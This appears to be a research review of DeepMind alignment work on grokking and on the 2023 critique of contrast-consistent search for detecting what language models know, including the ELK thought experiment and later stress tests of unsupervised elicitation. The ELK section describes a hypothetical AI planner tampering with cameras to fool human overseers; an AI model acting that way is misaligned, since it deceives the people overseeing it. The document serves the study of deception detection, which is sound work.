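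When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponentials in the probability formula with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without any weight decay, even though their parameter norm rose substantially. The researchers also removed the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down. Networks then generalised without the long delay, in one case reaching 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. In the researchers' view, weight decay works by limiting the growth of the logits.

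These experiments show that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling parameter norm, but efficiency may still matter. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in a large class of networks, training without weight decay keeps increasing the gap between the correct logit and the others relative to the size of the weights. This is very close to efficiency, and it is one of the built-in tendencies Varma and colleagues had suggested. Rounding errors would cut the process short. Neither slow growth nor rounding explains by itself why a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when some of its training data is removed.

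Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the parameter norm fixed throughout training and found that networks still grokked, but took exponentially longer at higher norms. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, found that raising the norm by 15% made grokking take 3.4 times as long, and that dividing the logits by a constant to restore their earlier scale removed 83–89% of the extra delay. Both results are compatible with circuit efficiency. At a fixed norm, a more efficient circuit still gives larger logits, but switching to it hardly reduces the loss if the logits are already very large.

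Other work extends or limits the theory. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, so the quantity that matters need not be the ordinary parameter norm. It also describes a rival account in which the network barely changes its internal features at first and learns new ones only later, which can delay generalisation without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also gives a mathematical model with a delay but no weight decay.

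In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) focused on learning speed. Small transformers learned modular division without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where models could memorise random answers faster than they could learn to divide. This supports the claim that grokking requires generalising to be slower than memorising, and shows that efficiency alone can't predict when grokking will occur.

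Filan proposed testing the theory more directly by finding grokking that doesn't come from weight decay, then shrinking the dataset and looking for ungrokking. Varma agreed that the theory predicts ungrokking there, but cautioned that dataset size might not be the right thing to vary if some other kind of efficiency was at work.

### Larger models and the team's verdict

Varma and colleagues doubted that the sharp jump would carry over to realistic tasks. The jump depends on a clean gap between fast, inefficient memorising and slow, efficient generalising. A language model uses many circuits for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably differ widely in speed and efficiency. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also notes that grokking is mostly limited to small artificial datasets and that attempts to find the standard form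 in realistic settings have failed.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that a language model improved on particular groups of questions after the loss on related training data had levelled off, but found no single late jump in its abilities. This only loosely resembles grokking in modular addition. Benchmark questions may need skills that the model learns from other training data, so a late improvement doesn't have to mean that one circuit has replaced another.

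The DeepMind team had already begun to move on when the paper came out. In the LessWrong discussion, one author said the project had taken longer than expected and been less useful for alignment than they had hoped. Shah and colleagues confirmed this in August 2024, writing that they still found the explanation of grokking compelling but that the hope of improving safety through a better understanding of training "has mostly not panned out". The findings might yet help to detect new capabilities. The team decided not to invest more in this kind of work, which it called the "science of deep learning", because it had more promising things to do, but it wanted other researchers to continue. Shah and Farquhar did not include it in the research areas they listed in July 2026.

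## December 2023: the critique of unsupervised knowledge discovery

The December 2023 paper came out of an attempt by members of DeepMind's alignment team to build a deception detector. They wanted to compare a language model's output with its knowledge, and they hoped to identify that knowledge using a recent method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They spent a long time trying to make CCS work. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained why they had lost confidence in it.

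### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the underlying problem with a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses the model to search for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras to show happy humans regardless of what is happening. A good enough model would contain information about the tampering, because tampering affects the footage it has to predict, but people couldn't detect it by watching the footage.

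Training the model to answer questions about what is really happening doesn't obviously help, because people can label only the cases they can check. In those cases, a model that reports the facts gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only where people are fooled, which is where the answers matter most. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the original report, called the first possibility "direct translation" and the second the "human simulator".

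It is easy to confuse what you know, what you think the model knows, and what the model actually knows. The DeepMind team found the idea of a method that needed no labels very attractive because it would avoid this confusion.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed CCS, a method that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It turns each question in a set of yes-or-no questions into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No", so exactly one of the two is correct. The researchers run both through the model and record its activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

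The most obvious difference between the two is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations, μ⁺, from each of them, and does the same for "No":

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Ideally, the main remaining difference is that one version is true and the other false. A linear probe then turns each set of activations into a probability of being true:

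p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Training adjusts only θ and b, and leaves the language model alone. It minimises the average over all n questions of a consistency term and a confidence term:

L = (1/n) Σ_i { [p(x_i⁺) − (1 − p(x_i⁻))]² + min(p(x_i⁺), p(x_i⁻))² }

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to every question, so the confidence term adds a penalty of 0.25 for each question answered that way. The final answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

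CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment to make half the answers go each way, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues argued that CCS could find truth because few other features in a language model would be consistent in this way.

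### Zero loss without truth

In their first theorem, Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet the CCS conditions perfectly. If h is any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has the lowest possible loss, and its final answer is h.

Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive, and someone adds "banana" to the end of half the prompts and "shed" to the rest. Let h be 1 for "banana" and 0 for "shed".

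| Last word | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 | 1 |
| shed | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 | 0 |

The loss is zero even though the probe classifies every "banana" review as positive and every "shed" review as negative, whatever the reviewer thought of the film. A probe that classified every review correctly would also have zero loss.

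Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers the values in between. Take a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 for the two versions of a question, and flip both outputs to 0.1 and 0.8. The answer changes from yes to no, but the consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it shrinks when an output is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and corrected it by including 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum, which makes the term 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, flipping the answers to any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, so any probe can be turned into any classifier with no change in loss.

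The theorems show that such probes exist, but CCS may not find them. A linear probe can't represent every function of the questions, and truth might still be the easiest feature for training to pick up. The theorems do refute the theoretical argument that a low loss indicates knowledge. Only experiments can show whether CCS works, because that depends on which features are most prominent in a model's activations.

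### Distractors, opinions and prompts

The experiments used Chinchilla, the 11-billion-parameter T5, and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with two standard techniques that don't use the CCS loss. They applied both techniques to the difference between the activations in each contrast pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into two groups. The researchers ran each method with 50 random seeds.

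With ordinary prompts about IMDb film reviews, all three methods classified the reviews accurately on Chinchilla. When the prompts ended in "banana" or "shed", accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means separated the two words instead. CCS gave mixed results that depended only on the probe's random starting values, and many of its probes distinguished "banana" from "shed" with 100% accuracy. Burns and colleagues had trained each probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Varma told Filan that the lower-loss probes were the ones that had found the distracting words, so this approach probably wouldn't have helped here. Some probes seemed to follow neither the words nor the reviews, and the team never worked out what those probes had learned.

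The distraction didn't always work. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still did well on Chinchilla, and the instruction-tuned T5 was generally more resistant to distraction. Varma's explanation was that Chinchilla had not been instruction-tuned, so a random word in the prompt could easily distract it.

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, a character described as an expert on film reviews. With Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion and did badly on the reviews themselves. The instruction-tuned T5 showed the same clear pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In another version, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla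 then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing relatively well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

The last prompt experiment had no distractor. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models that repeat common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the methods did poorly with a plain prompt, but better when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who interprets questions literally and avoids popular myths, or gave the same instructions without the professor. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use CCS on questions without known answers, because they couldn't tell which prompt to trust. The differences between prompts were less systematic for the other two models, and T5 without instruction tuning mostly performed at chance.

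CCS also agreed with PCA more often than their accuracies alone would predict, and on Chinchilla k-means did roughly as well as CCS with much less variation between runs. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the contrast pairs were doing most of the work and the consistency condition very little. That conclusion is a bit too strong. As Filan pointed out, citing an analysis by Scott Emmons, PCA rewards something similar. If X and Y are the positions of the two versions along some direction, PCA looks for the direction with the largest

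Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The first two terms are large when the statements are widely spread, which resembles confidence. The last term raises the total when X is high where Y is low, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore partly accounts for consistency, though the agreement still shows that CCS has little advantage over a simpler method.

### The exclusive-or dispute

Sam Marks, who had studied how language models represent true and false statements, objected that the banana result looked impossible. Both versions of a prompt end in the same word, so a probe that detects "banana" should give them the same output. If p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are both 1, the consistency term is [1 − (1 − 1)]² = 1, the worst possible value.

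Shah replied that the probe had learned the exclusive-or of the word and the label, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. A linear probe can't compute this from the two features separately, so the model must already encode it in a separate direction. Shah said it did, based on plots that were not in the paper.

A small example shows why normalisation doesn't remove this combination. Let w be +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed", and let l be +1 for the label "positive" and −1 for "negative". The product w·l records whether the two match, so it carries the same information as their exclusive-or. If the model stores w, l and w·l, the two versions of a review are

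(w, 1, w) and (w, −1, −w)

Half the reviews have each word, so the averages to subtract are (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). This leaves

(w, 0, w) and (w, 0, −w)

Normalisation removes the label, but the two versions still differ by 2w in the third position, so the word can still be recovered. Truth survives normalisation in the same way. "The sentiment is positive" is true when the label matches the review's sentiment, so truth is also a product, in this case of the label and the sentiment. Subtracting these averages therefore can't remove the distractor and keep the truth. An unsupervised method will tend to find whichever of the two the model stores on a larger scale.

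Marks found it very hard to believe that models routinely store such combinations and ran experiments to prove Shah wrong, but concluded that "Rohin was right and I was wrong." In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) tested Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on statements about where cities are, half of them negated. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The model has no obvious use for the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation", yet a linear probe could read it with almost perfect accuracy. It still could after Marks subtracted the averages for negated and unnegated statements, a step very much like the one in CCS.

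The evidence since then has been more mixed. In the discussion of Marks's post, someone who tried a similar test on a different model got over 90% accuracy on each of two features but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. Marks also noted that linear probes should generalise much worse than they do if these combinations were as prominent as ordinary features. In the LLaMA plots, the combinations were far less prominent. The tests support Shah's claim that a model can encode the exclusive-or of unrelated features, but they don't explain why the one involving "banana" was prominent enough in Chinchilla to keep unsupervised methods from finding the truth.

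It is also unclear whether these combinations serve any purpose in the model. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) showed that a linear probe can read almost anything from a rich enough network, even an untrained one. In one simulation, a probe could recover two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random network, although they explained only about a fifth of the variation in its activations. Marks had repeated the LLaMA tests with the model's weights shuffled, and thought the results suggested that the combinations didn't arise purely by chance. They could still be a by-product of useful computations, the explanation Marks favoured. Their origin matters little for CCS, because an accidental feature can mislead a probe as easily as a useful one.

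### Other entities' beliefs

The researchers worried more that a model's own beliefs would be hard to distinguish from other people's. A capable language model has to predict what many different people would say, so it probably represents their beliefs, which would be about as consistent as its own. Adding more logical conditions, such as requiring that anyone who believes A and "A implies B" also believes B, might rule out "banana" but wouldn't rule out Alice's beliefs. A model may even represent a version of itself that is wrong about the question under study, because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason.

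The experiments didn't establish this. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that the probes that seemed to follow Alice's opinion may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the label. They also ran a more direct test, using statements that implied a political stance and were associated with mistaken beliefs, to see whether CCS would pick up the beliefs of people who held that stance. This test produced mostly inconsistent probes with low accuracy. The researchers were disappointed, but most still gave their hypothesis a probability of 90–95%, and one gave it 75%.

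In the Alignment Forum post about the paper, five of its six authors said they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. In August 2024 Shah and colleagues admitted that the paper "didn't quite hit" its goal of showing that language models contain a large variety of truth-like features, especially ones that represent other agents' beliefs. They thought Chinchilla had probably been too weak to show these features, but they had still found many prominent features that met the CCS conditions and misled several methods.

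The 95% figure for CCS seems well supported, since the method lost its theoretical justification and did no better than k-means. The 70% figure depends much more on the argument about simulated beliefs, for which the paper has little direct evidence. One reader objected that Chinchilla was a poor test because it had learned only to imitate human text and so might have no beliefs of its own to discover. The researchers had anticipated a similar possibility and thought it would make a model's knowledge even harder to distinguish from its simulations.

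Varma was more hopeful about combining consistency conditions with some human labels. In the interview with Filan, Varma expected this to work fairly well up to a point, as long as researchers collected better labels whenever a probe failed. Researchers might also use the order in which a model computes its answers. If the model computes what is true before it computes what Alice thinks, beliefs that appear in earlier layers may be more likely to be the model's own.

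### Unsupervised elicitation since 2023

Some researchers have kept working on CCS itself. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes the direction that best separates true statements from false ones from the direction in which a statement's representation moves when its label changes. The two can differ when another feature overlaps with truth, so a probe that classifies well may be unsuitable for changing a model's behavior.

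The main new method is internal coherence maximisation, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced. It searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another, rather than for a direction in the activations. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels everything and the algorithm fixes any contradictions. The algorithm then splits the data into parts, trains the model on all but one, uses the trained model to relabel the remaining part, and repeats. On small training sets, fine-tuning a model on labels from this method has matched fine-tuning on correct ones.

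*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. A set of answers is coherent if the pretrained model assigns it a high probability as a whole, and preferring coherent answers guards against overfitting much as preferring simple explanations does. This is a good reason to expect better accuracy on ordinary tasks, but it doesn't remove the 2023 objection, because a set of answers that follows a political outlook could be just as coherent as a set of true ones.

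Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for this kind of failure on Llama 3.1 models. The methods they tested included CCS, PCA, several prompting methods, and probes trained with labels on an easy task in the hope that they would also work on a hard one. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political claims were correct, the predictions of nearly every method matched the claims' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. These results fit the DeepMind team's conclusion that unsupervised methods find whatever is most prominent, and the political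 claims are a far more natural test than adding "banana" and "shed".

The other tests used situations that the 2023 paper had not covered. In one, the methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. The score was the chance of ranking a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. Only the probe with labels from an easy task scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Another test mixed maths answers with political value judgements that have no correct answer. The methods' predictions were often as confident for the political judgements as for the maths answers, and one method marked every liberal answer as correct.

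Canavan and colleagues also looked for remedies. Combining many probes, or mixing labels from an easy task with the CCS loss, sometimes helped but never reliably. They briefly tried a 2024 method that sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, but it didn't change their overall conclusions. In the banana example, subtracting the averages for "banana" and "shed" reviews separately would remove the word and leave the sentiment. This works only if the clusters match the distractor, because the same step would remove the sentiment if the clusters matched that instead.

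The stress tests don't settle how well internal coherence maximisation would cope, because Canavan and colleagues used a prompting method that needs less compute and gives labels of similar accuracy, and did no fine-tuning. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, they warned that good results on standard benchmarks could give false confidence. For example, someone might use such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Without correct labels to check it against, people might not find out that it had failed until the damage was done.
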